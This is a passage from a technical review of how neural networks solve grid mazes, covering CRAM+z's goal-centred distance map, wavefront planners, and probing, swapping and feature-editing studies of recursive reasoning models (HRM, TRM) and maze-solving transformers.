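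Climbing can reach the goal without following a shortest path, because many longer routes can together outweigh one short one. Suppose $m = 5$ and a junction has two ways to the goal. One is a corridor of 11 moves. The other takes 13 moves and crosses a 5 × 5 room, which has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners. Counting only the shortest walks on each side, the corridor contributes $1/5^{12}$ to the junction's number and the room contributes $70/5^{14}$, which is 2.8 times as much. Longer walks widen the gap because the room has more places to double back, so climbing from this junction leads through the room.

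A larger $m$ makes such mistakes rarer. A detour of two extra moves ranks higher only if it offers more than about $m^2$ times as many routes. As $m$ goes to infinity, the logarithm of $z_i$ to base $m$ approaches $-(d+1)$, so the layer ranks cells by exact distance in that limit. *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) derives the same limit for a general signal that spreads backward from a goal and adds up over all possible histories. The wavefront method doesn't need this limit because it takes a minimum over neighbours instead of a sum.

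### From the map to a path

The finished model, CRAM+z, solves a maze in two stages. The hidden layer settles first. Then the answer cells start with every open cell on and follow the smooth descent, with extra terms that depend on the settled map. For each cell $i$ and each candidate $j$, which is either an open neighbour or $i$ itself, the model computes a weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_{j-i}} z_j}{\sum_k e^{\beta_{k-i}} z_k}.$$

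The sum in the denominator runs over the same candidates. The five learned numbers $\beta$, one for each direction and one for the cell itself, can bias the model toward some directions. Five more learned numbers set how strongly each weight lowers the cost of having both cells on.

In effect, each cell points to the neighbour with the largest weighted number. In the example maze that Hoover and colleagues show, the pointers form a tree with the goal at its root. A tree has no loops, so the old method works again. The descent prunes the tree from its leaves until only the path from the start remains. On the open ring, cells 3, 2 and 1 point along the short side and cells 5, 6 and 7 point along the long side. Cell 4 has a tie, which the direction weights break. If it points to cell 3, nothing points to cells 4 and 5, so both switch off, then 6, then 7, leaving only the short route.

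The weights use ratios because the raw values of $z$ become extremely small. With $m = 5$, each move along a corridor divides $z$ by about 4.8, so 50 moves divide it by about $10^{34}$, and the longest distance in the development mazes was 152. Dividing by the sum of nearby values removes the scale and keeps their relative sizes.

The direction weights also have to reproduce the tie-break. Two neighbours that are equally close to the goal may have different numbers because one has more routes. The weights must be large enough to outweigh that difference, but not so large that a cell points away from the goal. The proof about climbing covers only the unweighted numbers, so it doesn't rule out bad direction weights, but training evidently found good ones.

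### Scores, failed variants and what the designers supplied

In each of three training runs, the network solved 999 of the 1,000 Maze-Hard test mazes after about half a minute of training. All three runs failed on the same maze, which has a six-cell dead end along the border, right beside the path. The dead-end cells kept one another on through the costs that CRAM+z inherits from the original model, so the fault is in the pruning rather than the map of distances.

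The other models in the table, apart from the neural cellular automaton, are larger networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. One of them, from *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), is also energy-based. Scores are percentages of test mazes solved. The Maze-Unique scores are averages over three runs by Hoover and colleagues, except for the Equilibrium Reasoner's, which is the published figure. The other models' Maze-Hard scores come from their developers.

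| Model | Learned numbers | Maze-Unique | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.0 | 74.5 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 6.8 million | 92.2 | 85.3 |
| Fixed-Point Reasoner | 6.8 million | – | 87.0 |
| Energy-Based Reasoner | 1.8 million | 89.8 | 88.3 |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 264,000 | 93.0 | – |
| Tiny Recursive Message Passing | 61,000 | 99.2 | – |
| Neural cellular automaton | 41,000 | – | 89.2 |
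| CRAM | 18 | 100 | 0 |
| CRAM+z | 29 | – | 99.9 |

The larger models' Maze-Unique scores vary widely between studies and between runs. Huang and colleagues reported 44.9% for the Tiny Recursive Model, less than half of what Hoover and colleagues measured. A smaller version of the Equilibrium Reasoner solved 100%, 99.6% and 0% of the mazes in three runs that differed only in their random seed. Ordinary networks of up to 64 layers, with no layers repeated, solved none of the mazes.

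The larger models in the table receive a maze as a grid of symbols and must learn what the goal symbol means, which cells are adjacent and that distance matters. Hoover and colleagues built all of this into their network, so the table doesn't show that 29 parameters can learn what 27 million can't. They chose the hidden layer, its energy, the sum over open neighbours, the unit input at the goal, the order of the two stages and the all-on starting board. Training sets only one parameter in the hidden layer's own dynamics, $m$, which controls how fast the signal fades. The $\beta$ parameters affect how the answer cells use the map but not how it forms.

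Two failed variants show how much depended on these choices. In one, Hoover and colleagues replaced the fixed input at the goal with a learned input for each kind of cell. This variant solved 0 of 300 development mazes, so the model did not learn that the signal should start at the goal. The other replaced the normalised weights with a separate gate for each pair of cells, and solved 0 of 100. Hoover and colleagues acknowledge that learning such hidden quantities without knowing the task in advance remains an open problem.

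CRAM+z is still useful evidence about the task. The 18-parameter and 29-parameter models share the same local costs, but only the larger one, which has a map centred on the goal, can handle loops. The smaller model's failure doesn't prove that every solver needs such a map, since a flood from the start would also give distances.

### Waves that keep exact distances

He and Wu solved Maze-Hard with a front that does record exact distance. Their paper mainly presents a theory of the brain, and the maze planner illustrates its claim that a goal acts through a signal travelling backward from the goal. The planner activates the goal cell, and a silent cell becomes active one step after any of its neighbours. Each cell also has a fatigue number, which jumps by 4 when the cell is active and then decays by 1% per step. Fatigue keeps a cell silent for about 208 steps, which is long enough for the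 front to move on. The front therefore passes each cell once, at a time equal to the cell's distance from the goal. Cells farther from the goal were active more recently, so they have more fatigue left. The path begins at the start and repeatedly moves to the neighbour with the least fatigue.

This is breadth-first search, and it found a shortest path in all 1,000 Maze-Hard test mazes. He and Wu used the training mazes to choose the tie-breaking order of directions and whether the front begins at the goal or at the start. With those choices, it also matched every label. With the same constants, it solved 100 loop-free mazes at each of three sizes, up to 240 × 240 cells.

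As a control, He and Wu removed the signal from the goal and kept only local rules extracted from 3 × 3 windows of the training solutions: a path never enters a wall, each end has one path neighbour, and every other path cell has two. A network built to satisfy these rules found a valid path in 0% of the Maze-Hard test mazes. CRAM's result was also zero, but the control differs from the planner in its search procedure as well as in lacking the signal. He and Wu also didn't test the control on their loop-free mazes, where local rules can be enough, as dead-end filling shows.

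He and Wu cite an older planner of this kind. Ponulak and Hopfield (2013) simulated it with about 2,000 model neurons in *Rapid, parallel path planning by propagating wavefronts of spiking neural activity*. Each neuron responds to one place, as some cells in a rat's hippocampus do, and exploring the environment connects neurons for nearby places. Planning starts when the neurons for the target are made to fire. A wave of single spikes then spreads outward, and fatigue prevents a second wave from entering an area the first has crossed.

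This model stores its map in the connections between neurons, not in their activity. As the wave passes, a learning rule strengthens connections that point back toward its source. After one wave, the simulated animal can follow the stronger connections to the target from any starting place, but a new target requires resetting the connections and sending another wave.

With several targets, the first wave to reach a place determines which target the animal heads for from there, so the animal goes to the nearest one. Ponulak and Hopfield handle unequal rewards by launching the wave earlier from better targets, which has the same effect as moving them closer. In the hidden layer of CRAM+z, signals from several goals would instead add up, so enough distant goals could together outweigh a single nearer one.

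## Recursive reasoning models on 30 × 30 mazes

Hoover and colleagues gave CRAM+z a layer that spreads a signal from the goal. Two of the larger models in their comparison, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), have no such layer, yet they solve most of the mazes in Maze-Hard, including those with loops. Any signal that spreads outward from the goal in these models would have been learned in training. Researchers have since zeroed, swapped and disturbed the models' internal states. Their results show quite a lot about how fast information travels through a maze, but much less about what that information is.

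### Two states, updated in turn

HRM, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, receives a maze as a list of 900 symbols, one per cell. It keeps a low-level state $z_L$ and a high-level state $z_H$, each with 512 numbers per cell. A separate four-layer transformer updates each state. Transformers pass information between cells through *attention*, which gives each cell a weighted sum of contributions from every cell in the maze. Each weight depends on what the two cells involved currently hold.

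If $x$ is the encoded maze, the two updates are

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\ z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\ z_L).$$

HRM makes two low-level updates, then one high-level update, and does this twice. These six updates form a *segment*, which has 24 layers. An output layer then computes the answer from $z_H$ alone. Each later segment starts from the previous segment's final states, and HRM runs up to 16 segments, or 384 layers in all.

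HRM's training measures the error after every segment and doesn't pass it back to earlier segments. The first segment is therefore penalised for anything short of the complete path, even though it has only 24 layers to find it. This favours any method that finds long paths quickly. DT-VIN's training, by contrast, didn't measure the error at layers that the goal's signal could not yet have reached.

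TRM is a simplification of HRM, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) describes in *Less is More*. A single two-layer network $f$ updates both states, now called $z$ and $y$:

$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z), \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z).$$

On mazes, each segment has three cycles, each with four updates to $z$ and one to $y$, for a total of 30 layers. Jolicoeur-Martineau drops the idea of a hierarchy and interprets $y$ as the current answer and $z$ as working notes for improving it.

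Even the second state may be unnecessary. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced TRM's two states with one whose numbers change at different speeds, and read the answer only from the slower half. At its best, this model solved 94.2% of the Maze-Hard test mazes, compared with 94.5% for TRM. TRM's score here is well above its published one because Glass and colleagues corrected the training data. TRM's code makes extra training mazes by rotating and reflecting the originals together with their labelled paths, but a rotated path no longer follows the tie-break that the test labels use.

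### How fast a signal could travel

All Maze-Hard mazes have a shortest path longer than 110. Wang and colleagues measured difficulty by path length because the running time of a parallel wavefront search is proportional to it. If HRM ran such a search at one cell per layer, the goal's signal would need five segments to travel 110 moves. At one cell per update, it would need 19 segments, more than the model has. Either way, mazes with longer paths should take longer to solve.

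Attention removes this limit, since any cell can read from any other in a single layer. Every cell could learn where the goal is almost immediately. That isn't enough to find a route, because the distance through the maze depends on the walls in between, but attention could speed up that calculation too. Let $D_k(s,t)$ be the distance from cell $s$ to cell $t$ if it is at most $k$ moves, and infinity otherwise. Then

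$$D_{2k}(s,t) = \min_u \bigl[D_k(s,u) + D_k(u,t)\bigr].$$

Each round doubles the distance covered, so seven rounds are enough for 128 moves, whereas value iteration would need about 128 sweeps. But each cell would have to store its distance to every other open cell, which could mean several hundred numbers, and the network also needs room for everything else it computes. A trained network might find an approximation that needs less storage. Either way, a signal from the goal in HRM or TRM does not have to look like a front that advances one cell at a time.

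Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried TRM without attention, and it solved none of the test mazes. This version still mixed information across all 900 positions, so its failure doesn't show that mazes require long-range communication. But its mixing weights were fixed, so each cell drew on the others in the same way for every maze. It also had 19 million parameters, nearly three times as many as the version with attention, and Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that this excess capacity contributed to the failure.

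### When the path appears

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, ran the released HRM for all 16 segments on 300 mazes and checked the answer after each segment. They counted a path as valid if it joined the start and the goal, avoided walls and had no branches, even if it wasn't the shortest. The share of valid paths was 24.7% after the first segment and 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%.

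By the end of the second segment, HRM had drawn a valid path in most mazes. A front moving out from the goal at one cell per layer would have covered only 48 moves by then. Two such fronts, one from each end, would have covered 96 moves between them, too few to meet on a path of more than 110 moves. Fronts this slow can't explain the result, but a front that uses attention to move more than one cell per layer could.

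HRM might solve mazes mostly without a signal from the goal. It could, for example, fill in dead ends, which takes no longer on a long path than on a short one. Dead-end filling alone would leave loops open, and the resulting branches would make the path invalid, so HRM must do something more. It might remove dead ends first and then choose between the remaining routes. Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's answer at intermediate steps and thought that it first explored several paths at once, then eliminated blocked or inefficient ones, and then refined an outline. They present this as a first impression from pictures and say they can't yet identify the algorithm.

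A better test would compare solution times for near and distant goals. Maze-Hard is poorly suited to this comparison because all its paths are long. Rodrigues and Kang report averages over all mazes, not results by path length.

Ren and Liu (2026) argue in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM guesses. Their evidence comes mainly from Sudoku, where the error on a single puzzle often stays flat for many segments and then drops to zero in one. They think that HRM jumps to a resting point, a state that further segments leave unchanged, and may get stuck there even if the answer is wrong. In mazes, they found that successful answers nearly always appeared in very early segments, so there was little sign of a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. Most failures occurred because the model did not settle.

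On a few mazes, HRM had two rival resting points, one correct and one wrong. This is some evidence against value iteration as a full description of HRM, since discounted value iteration has only one resting point per maze. HRM could still compute something like a value map as part of a less orderly process.

### Zeroing and swapping the two states

Rodrigues and Kang tested which state matters by zeroing each one in turn, then by replacing it with the same state from a run on a different maze. The table shows the change in the share of valid paths, in percentage points. Without intervention, the share was 93.5% in the zeroing experiments and 92.0% in the replacement experiments.

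| Intervention | High-level state | Low-level state |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroed at every step | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zeroed at one step before the last | Comparatively small | At most a 4.5-point fall |
| Zeroed at the last step only | −38.5 | At most a 4.5-point fall |
| Swapped at step 4 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Swapped at the last step | −26 | −43 to −56 |

Zeroing the states suggests that the high-level state matters more, while swapping them between mazes suggests that the low-level state does. These results are compatible because the network can refill an empty low-level state from the maze and the high-level state, but evidently relies on the wrong information in a low-level state from another maze.

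HRM depends only partly on the high-level state, $z_H$, that it carries into the last step. When Rodrigues and Kang zeroed $z_H$ at that step, HRM still drew a valid path in 55% of mazes. The output layer reads only $z_H$, so if that state had still been zero when the network produced its answer, every cell would have got the same label and no path would have been valid. HRM must therefore have rebuilt most of the answer within one segment.

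When HRM's low-level state is replaced at step 4 with one from another maze, the share of valid paths falls by 43 points, even though the model receives the correct maze in each of the 11 remaining segments. Bansal and colleagues' convolutional solver recovered fully from a similar swap, so by this test HRM depends much more on its own earlier computation.

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that $z_L$ carries an intermediate version of the path. That is plausible, but the share of valid paths can't establish it, because a low-level state that held distances from the wrong goal, or the positions of the wrong walls, could lower that share just as much. If $z_L$ holds a path, a swap should shift the drawn route towards the other maze's solution. If it holds a value map, the route should instead tend to leave each cell in the direction that led closer to the goal in the other maze. Rodrigues and Kang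 do not report either comparison for mazes.

Later segments add little. Freezing either state partway through changed the share of valid paths only slightly, as did moving the high-level state from step 15 back to step 2. Most of the useful computation has therefore happened by the time these experiments begin, and an intervention at step 4 is probably too late to catch a signal as it first spreads across the maze.

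### Path properties that probes can read

Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes on both states. At the last step, one probe on the high-level state predicted with 95.7% accuracy whether HRM's path was valid, and another predicted with 98.8% accuracy whether a given cell was on the labelled shortest path. The accuracies for the low-level state were 92.1% and 98.9%.

A linear probe works by finding a direction in the space of activations along which the two classes differ. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the replacement

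$$z \leftarrow z - (z \cdot w)\,w$$

removes everything the state holds along it. Removing the probes' directions hurt HRM no more than removing random ones, so the network does not seem to depend on those particular directions. The test is weak, however, because it removes only one direction out of 512, and HRM may store the same information along several others.

A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, did not isolate a small group of important features either. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of valid paths by 2.99 points, compared with 3.35 for 50 random ones. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM spreads its computation widely across the state, but acknowledge that ranking features by activity may be the wrong way to find the important ones.

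### How far a disturbance spreads

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured how far one cell's state affects others. They added random noise to the state of a single cell $v$, let the network continue, and measured the resulting change $A(u,v)$ in the state of every cell $u$ on the maze's path. Their locality score is the share of the total change that stays close to the source:

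$$L(v) = \frac{\sum_{u \in N(v)} A(u,v)}{\sum_u A(u,v)}.$$

Here $N(v)$ contains $v$ and the cells one step from it along the path. If the change spread evenly over the whole path, the average score would be 0.026, as expected for three cells on a path of about 115.

Noise in HRM's high-level state had a score of 0.373 within a cycle, about 14 times the baseline. The corresponding score in TRM was 0.580. Miyanishi and Morimura therefore describe high-level updates as local writes, although one might expect a high-level state to handle the whole route at once.

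These scores may overstate how local the communication is. Each transformer layer adds its result to what a cell already holds, so a disturbed cell tends to stay disturbed. Miyanishi and Morimura's heatmaps for HRM show the change concentrated on the source cell. A high score can therefore result from cells mostly keeping what they already hold, whether or not they pass anything to their neighbours. Which of the two states is more local also depends on the measure. With noise, the high-level state was at least as local as the low-level one in both models. With derivatives, which describe the effect of very small changes, HRM's low-level update was more local, with 0.331 of the influence on a cell coming from the cell itself, compared with 0.225 for the high-level update.

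The low scores are more useful for judging whether there is a front. When Miyanishi and Morimura followed a disturbance in TRM's high-level state into the next cycle, its score fell from 0.580 to 0.039. They interpret this as many local writes accumulating into a solution for the whole maze. But the disturbance spreads too fast for a signal that moves one cell per layer. A TRM cycle has ten layers, so such a signal could reach at most ten path cells on each side of the source, or 21 cells in total. Even if it spread evenly over those cells, the score would be 3/21, or about 0.14. Noise in TRM's low-level state scored 0.032 within a single cycle. In both cases, the disturbance seems to reach most of the path almost at once, which attention makes possible.

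Miyanishi and Morimura warn that a very weak effect can look broad because what remains of it is mostly diffuse. Their experiment also puts noise into cells all along the path, without singling out the goal. If a network spread value from the goal, a disturbance near the goal should affect distant cells more than a disturbance far away affects cells near the goal. Averaging over all the disturbed cells would hide that difference.

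### An agent that keeps its state between moves

Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, used reinforcement learning to train a smaller version of HRM to navigate mazes that change as it moves through them. The model has about 541,000 parameters, and each of its states holds 64 numbers per cell. One of the two training environments has four rooms joined by four doors, one of which is always closed. The other is a random maze with five doors that open and close independently. The start and goal also vary. After training, the agent reached the goal in about 99% of episodes in both environments, and its average route was close to the theoretical optimum of about ten steps.

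HRM-Agent's output is closer to value than the other models' outputs. For each of the four moves, it predicts the total discounted reward that will follow, with a discount factor of 0.95. The training target for each prediction comes from a sampled Bellman backup. That backup runs over the agent's recorded experience during training, so it doesn't show that the trained network computes values for the other cells, or spreads them from the goal, when it receives a new maze.

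Dang and Rawlinson compared two versions of the agent. One started each move with the states left over from the previous move, and the other started each move from the same random state. They tracked how far the states were from their final values as the network ran. In the random maze, carrying the states over made them settle faster, even when a door had just opened or closed. A door change only made the states start further from their final values. Four of the five training runs with carried-over states also learned faster than the runs without them.

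Dang and Rawlinson take this as evidence that the states contain a planned path. But a value map would give much the same result. When the agent moves one cell and no door changes, every cell keeps its value, so a carried-over map would already be correct. When a door closes, only the cells whose best route used that door need new values. Almost any encoding of the walls and the goal would also carry over well, since most of the maze stays the same between moves.

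Closing a door far from the agent's route could separate these possibilities, because it changes the values of the cells behind the door but does not change the agent's path. Dang and Rawlinson pooled all door changes and did not probe the states or intervene on them.

### Distance to the goal

Rodrigues and Kang tried to read several quantities from HRM, including each cell's distance to the goal. They give no result for this distance because they judged the score unreliable, and they report no test of whether the network uses it.

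Rodrigues and Kang's nearest substitute for a full distance map is a probe for whether a cell is within five moves of the goal. It was right 98.0% of the time on the high-level state, but always answering "no" would be right at least 93% of the time on an even sample of cells, because at most 61 of the 900 cells can be that close, even without walls. When they refitted the probes to compare their directions, accuracy was 84.9%, and the direction changed almost completely between random seeds. The average cosine similarity was 0.06, compared with 0.77 for the probe that identifies cells on the shortest path. The low-level state did somewhat better, with 89.8% accuracy and a similarity of 0.34. Nearness to the goal would also be a poor substitute for a full distance map because a network could mark the cells around the goal without encoding anything about the far end of the maze.

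None of the studies cited here measured a map of distances to the goal in HRM or TRM and then altered it to see whether the path changed accordingly. Glass and colleagues reviewed later work in November 2026, including many attempts to make these models more accurate or more stable, but mentioned no such experiment.

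## Transformers that read a maze as text

HRM and TRM hold a separate list of numbers for every cell, which gives a value map an obvious place to form. Other maze-solving transformers receive a line of text that lists the openings between cells, then write a route one cell at a time. Researchers have found a map of the maze inside these models and have changed the models' routes by editing it. They know much less about how the models choose the right branch at a fork, where a value map would be useful.

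### From a list of openings to a route

The text lists the pairs of neighbouring cells with no wall between them, in shuffled order, followed by the start, the target and the path. A very small maze might look like this:

- Openings: (0,2)–(1,2); (0,1)–(0,0); (1,0)–(0,0); (0,1)–(0,2);
- Start: (0,1)
- Target: (1,0)
- Path: (0,1), (0,0), (1,0)

Each coordinate pair and each semicolon is one *token*, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. In training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. In testing, it receives everything up to the token that marks the start of the path, and writes the rest.

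Two moves are open from (0,1), and nothing near the start shows which is right. The only reason to choose (0,0) is that it connects to the target, so the model has to take the target into account in its first move, before it has written any of the cells in between.

Next-token training can make this first move very hard to learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, studied the problem on *star graphs*, in which several chains of nodes lead away from the start and one of them ends at the target. During training the model sees the correct path so far, so it can predict most nodes by finding the previous node in the list of edges and copying the node it leads to. Only the first node requires working out which chain reaches the target. With $d$ chains, the trained models got about $1/d$ of the test graphs right, the rate expected from guessing, although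 they fitted up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly. Training the models to write the path backward from the target largely solved the problem, because only one edge leads into each node along the way.

Reversal would probably help less in a maze. A star graph lists each edge with the node nearer the start first, but an opening in a maze has no direction, and the path back from the target also has forks. However, some mazes have a target only a few steps from the start, which gives the model some easy cases to build on during training. Transformers do learn to solve small mazes by next-token prediction.

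### Reading the maze from one marker

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) analysed two such models in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. The larger, jirpy, has 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters. On unseen loop-free mazes of 6 × 6 cells, it wrote exactly the right path 82.4% of the time. It finished at the target in 99.2% of mazes, but sometimes went through a wall to get there. Given the correct path so far, it predicted the next cell correctly 99.2% of the time at a random point along the path, but only 86.7% of the time on the first move from the start.

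Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for a map of the maze by training linear probes on jirpy's activations at the marker that opens the path. Each probe predicted whether there was a wall on one side of one cell. Together, the probes could reconstruct the maze with few errors from a single list of 256 numbers, and they did best at layer 2. On a 6 × 6 grid, 24 of the 144 predictions are easy because they concern the outer walls, which never change. The inner walls differ from maze to maze, so the marker's activations must contain most of the layout. The map became readable during the periods of training when jirpy's performance improved most sharply, which suggests but doesn't prove that jirpy uses the map.

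The other model, hallway, has about 1.2 million parameters and trained only on mazes without forks. Ivanitskiy and colleagues examined its attention heads, the units that run in parallel within a layer and each draw information from selected earlier tokens. One head in a late layer consistently favoured cells one open step from the current cell, so they named it an *adjacency head*. Such a head could keep the route from going through walls, but it can't choose a branch at a fork, because every branch is open. Another head attended to the marker just after the target. They suggest that later heads might use this to find the target and choose a branch, but they left testing this to future work.

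The probes found a clear map in jirpy but not in hallway, the model with the adjacency head. Together, these findings don't show that the model builds a map which an adjacency head then reads.

### Opening a wall by switching on a feature

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a map affects the route. Its two models, Stan and Terry, each had six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry solved 94.3%. Stan learned a separate code for each position in the text, while Terry used rotary encoding, which represents how far apart two tokens are. Both trained only on mazes without loops.

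The first layer begins to build the map by collecting information about each opening's two coordinates at the semicolon that follows it. The semicolon attends to the coordinates, which are one and three tokens back. All four of Terry's first-layer heads do this, as do three of Stan's eight. Stan's three heads divide the cells like the squares of a chessboard, with one attending mainly to even cells and the other two mainly to odd ones. Every opening joins an even cell to an odd one, so together the heads can pick up both ends.

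To find out how the models store this information, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which Rodrigues and Kang also tried on HRM, on the activations after the first layer. Each one approximates a list of activations $h$ as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

The weights $f_i$ are the *features*, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the size of the features, so nearly all of them are zero on any one input. Here there were 2,048 features for 512 activations, but on average only about 21 features were active at once in Terry and 28 in Stan. Because so few are active, a single feature can often represent a single fact.

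Simple classifiers then identified the features that showed which opening came before a semicolon. Both models have one feature for each opening, and Stan also has a general feature that all openings share. This shared feature may explain why earlier attempts to edit such maps with probes failed. A single probe direction could mix an opening's own feature with the shared one, so changing it would disturb both.

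Spies and colleagues could then edit the map without changing the text. They added an opening by setting its feature to the highest value seen in a sample of data, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the model then behaved as though it were in the altered maze. In one example, switching on Terry's feature for the opening between (1,2) and (1,3) made Terry route its path through the wall between those cells. For Stan, 35% of additions worked. The models therefore use the stored map to choose their routes.

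Additions worked better than removals. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that an opening exists than on the absence of such signs. But the comparison rests on Terry alone, because Stan failed on all the removal tests. Those tests used mazes that included the extra opening to be closed, and Stan couldn't handle texts with more openings than it had seen in training.

The method may also give additions an advantage over removals. A missing opening has no semicolon of its own, so Spies and colleagues added it by switching on its feature at every semicolon, 24 times in a full 5 × 5 maze. To remove an opening, they cleared it only from the semicolon that records it, and later layers can still use its two coordinates, which remain in the text.

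When adding an opening successfully changes a model's path, the old route is still open, so the model has selected one of two usable routes, even though its training mazes had no loops. It may compare distances, or it may select openings that lead in the target's general direction, which would often give the same answer.

### The map and the target

The features for openings can't contain value, because the openings come before the target in the text and each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens. If the maze and start stay the same, changing the target therefore leaves every activation in the list of openings unchanged. These features serve as a transition model, and their nearest counterpart in a VIN is the obstacle image.

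A value map depends on the target's position, so it could form only at the target token or later, which leaves just a few tokens before the first move. If values spread one cell per layer, they would travel at most six cells in Stan or Terry, but a route through a 6 × 6 maze can be much longer. Each token's 512 activations would, however, have enough room for a value map of the models' 49-cell grid.

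Jirpy's wall probes could be adapted to predict each cell's distance from the target instead of the presence of a wall. If the model uses these distances to choose its path, the predictions should change when the target moves within the same maze, and editing the distances should redirect the path. Neither Ivanitskiy and colleagues nor Spies and colleagues report such an experiment, so their results establish that transformers can build and use a map of the maze, but not that value spreads over it.

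As with DT-Net, good routes through loop-free mazes can't fill this gap. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also tested jirpy on 6 × 6 mazes with some extra openings, which can create loops. Its route matched the labelled shortest path in 70.7% of them, though it may have found a shortest path more often, since some of these mazes have more than one. Jirpy can therefore handle at least some loops, but we can't tell how from the score.

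### Training on more than the next cell

The first move is hard partly because of what next-token training rewards, and a different training objective can make a large difference. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, 2024) compares next-token training with an objective called MLM-U, which hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and trains the model to predict them from the rest. The model must therefore often predict cells several steps ahead of or behind the ones it can see.

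Each model had 8 million parameters and trained on 100,000 loop-free mazes. The table shows the percentage of unseen mazes for which each model output exactly the right path.

| Training objective | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| MLM-U | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |

On 10 × 10 mazes, the next-token model fitted its training data faster, but its accuracy on new mazes levelled off below 50%. MLM-U needed only 25,000 training mazes to solve mazes of that size perfectly.

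The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training objective, because the MLM-U models had an encoder and a decoder while the next-token models had only a decoder. Nolte and colleagues chose the decoder-only design because next-token training did worse with an encoder-decoder on 10 × 10 mazes, so the architecture alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Some failures also had little to do with choosing a route. With less precise position codes, the MLM-U model scored only about 40% on 30 × 30 mazes. In a related test on training mazes, the less precise model generally followed the right path but skipped some cells and repeated others.

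The advantage also held on mazes with randomly placed walls, which can have several shortest paths. On 30 × 30 mazes, the MLM-U model matched the labelled path in 85.5% of cases. A next-token model with 175 million parameters matched it in 19.3%, or 70.2% when its training text also included the steps of a search algorithm.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. It studied models with extra outputs that predict later tokens. On star graphs with two chains of five nodes, models trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they had. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

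They then analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on even smaller graphs. Suppose the edges are S→A, B→E, A→C and S→B, and the text ends with the target E and then the start S. The right answer is B, and the trained model finds it in two steps:

1. In the first layer, the final S attends one token back and collects E. The E in the edge B→E also attends one token back and collects B.
2. In the second layer, the final S finds the matching E in the list of edges and reads off B.

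The extra output helps because its correct answer is E, which always comes just before the final S, so it directly trains the first layer to attend one token back. With next-token training alone, the only correct answer is B, which never appears just before the final S. Huang and colleagues prove that early training then pushes the first layer's attention away from that position.

The proof covers a path with one intermediate node and a particular text order, so it can't explain the maze results by itself. But Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on larger star graphs. Their extra outputs differ from MLM-U's hidden tokens, although both objectives train the model to predict later steps of the path before it can reach them by copying.

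### How a transformer might choose the branch

Tracing back from the target also appears in small transformers without help from extra outputs. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained an eight-layer model to name only the first node on the correct chain of a star graph. It learned this when the target was three steps away, but not four. When it succeeded with three or more chains, its attention was concentrated on the edges between the target and the start, whereas when it failed, its attention was spread almost evenly over the chains. These attention patterns don't establish that the backward steps produce the answer. Researchers have traced the choice of path more fully in transformers trained on trees.

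A transformer can also choose a branch without working through the route step by step. The model in *Spectral Journey* (2025) finds shortest paths using distances between learned codes for the edges of a graph. If these distances roughly match the number of steps to the target, they can serve as a value map even though no values have spread outward from the goal.

This complicates attempts to find value with probes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it acted in grid worlds. The probes predicted the agent's distance from the goal with an average error of about three steps, or 2.67 in the best case after the model had reasoned about its move. They predicted this distance only for the agent's current cell, so the result doesn't show that the model has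 a map of distances across the grid.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, show that a successful probe for value can be misleading. They gave a three-layer transformer a record of an agent's exploration, including any rewards, and trained it to choose the best action from a given place. In an open 5 × 5 grid, a probe could accurately read the value of the agent's position, but it was even better at predicting a version of value based on straight-line distance. The model seemed to locate the agent and the goal, then move toward the goal.

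That method fails in a branching maze, where the same kind of model learned something else. Fang and Rajan tested the model on a binary tree with 127 places. The best move is up towards the root, except at the six places on the path from the root down to the reward, where the agent must turn left or right. The probe could read value only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent through the maze.

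The model instead seemed to mark the remembered moves that lay on the path between root and reward. Probes could identify such moves in earlier layers when they were near the reward than when they were at middle distances, so Fang and Rajan suggest that the marking spreads outward from the reward. But probe accuracy also rose early for the moves farthest from the reward, so the pattern was not a steady outward spread. Letting the final layer attend only to memories of the agent's current place did not affect the model's choice, which suggests that earlier layers had already stored the answer there. The marks record whether a move is on the path and don't require a number that shrinks with distance.

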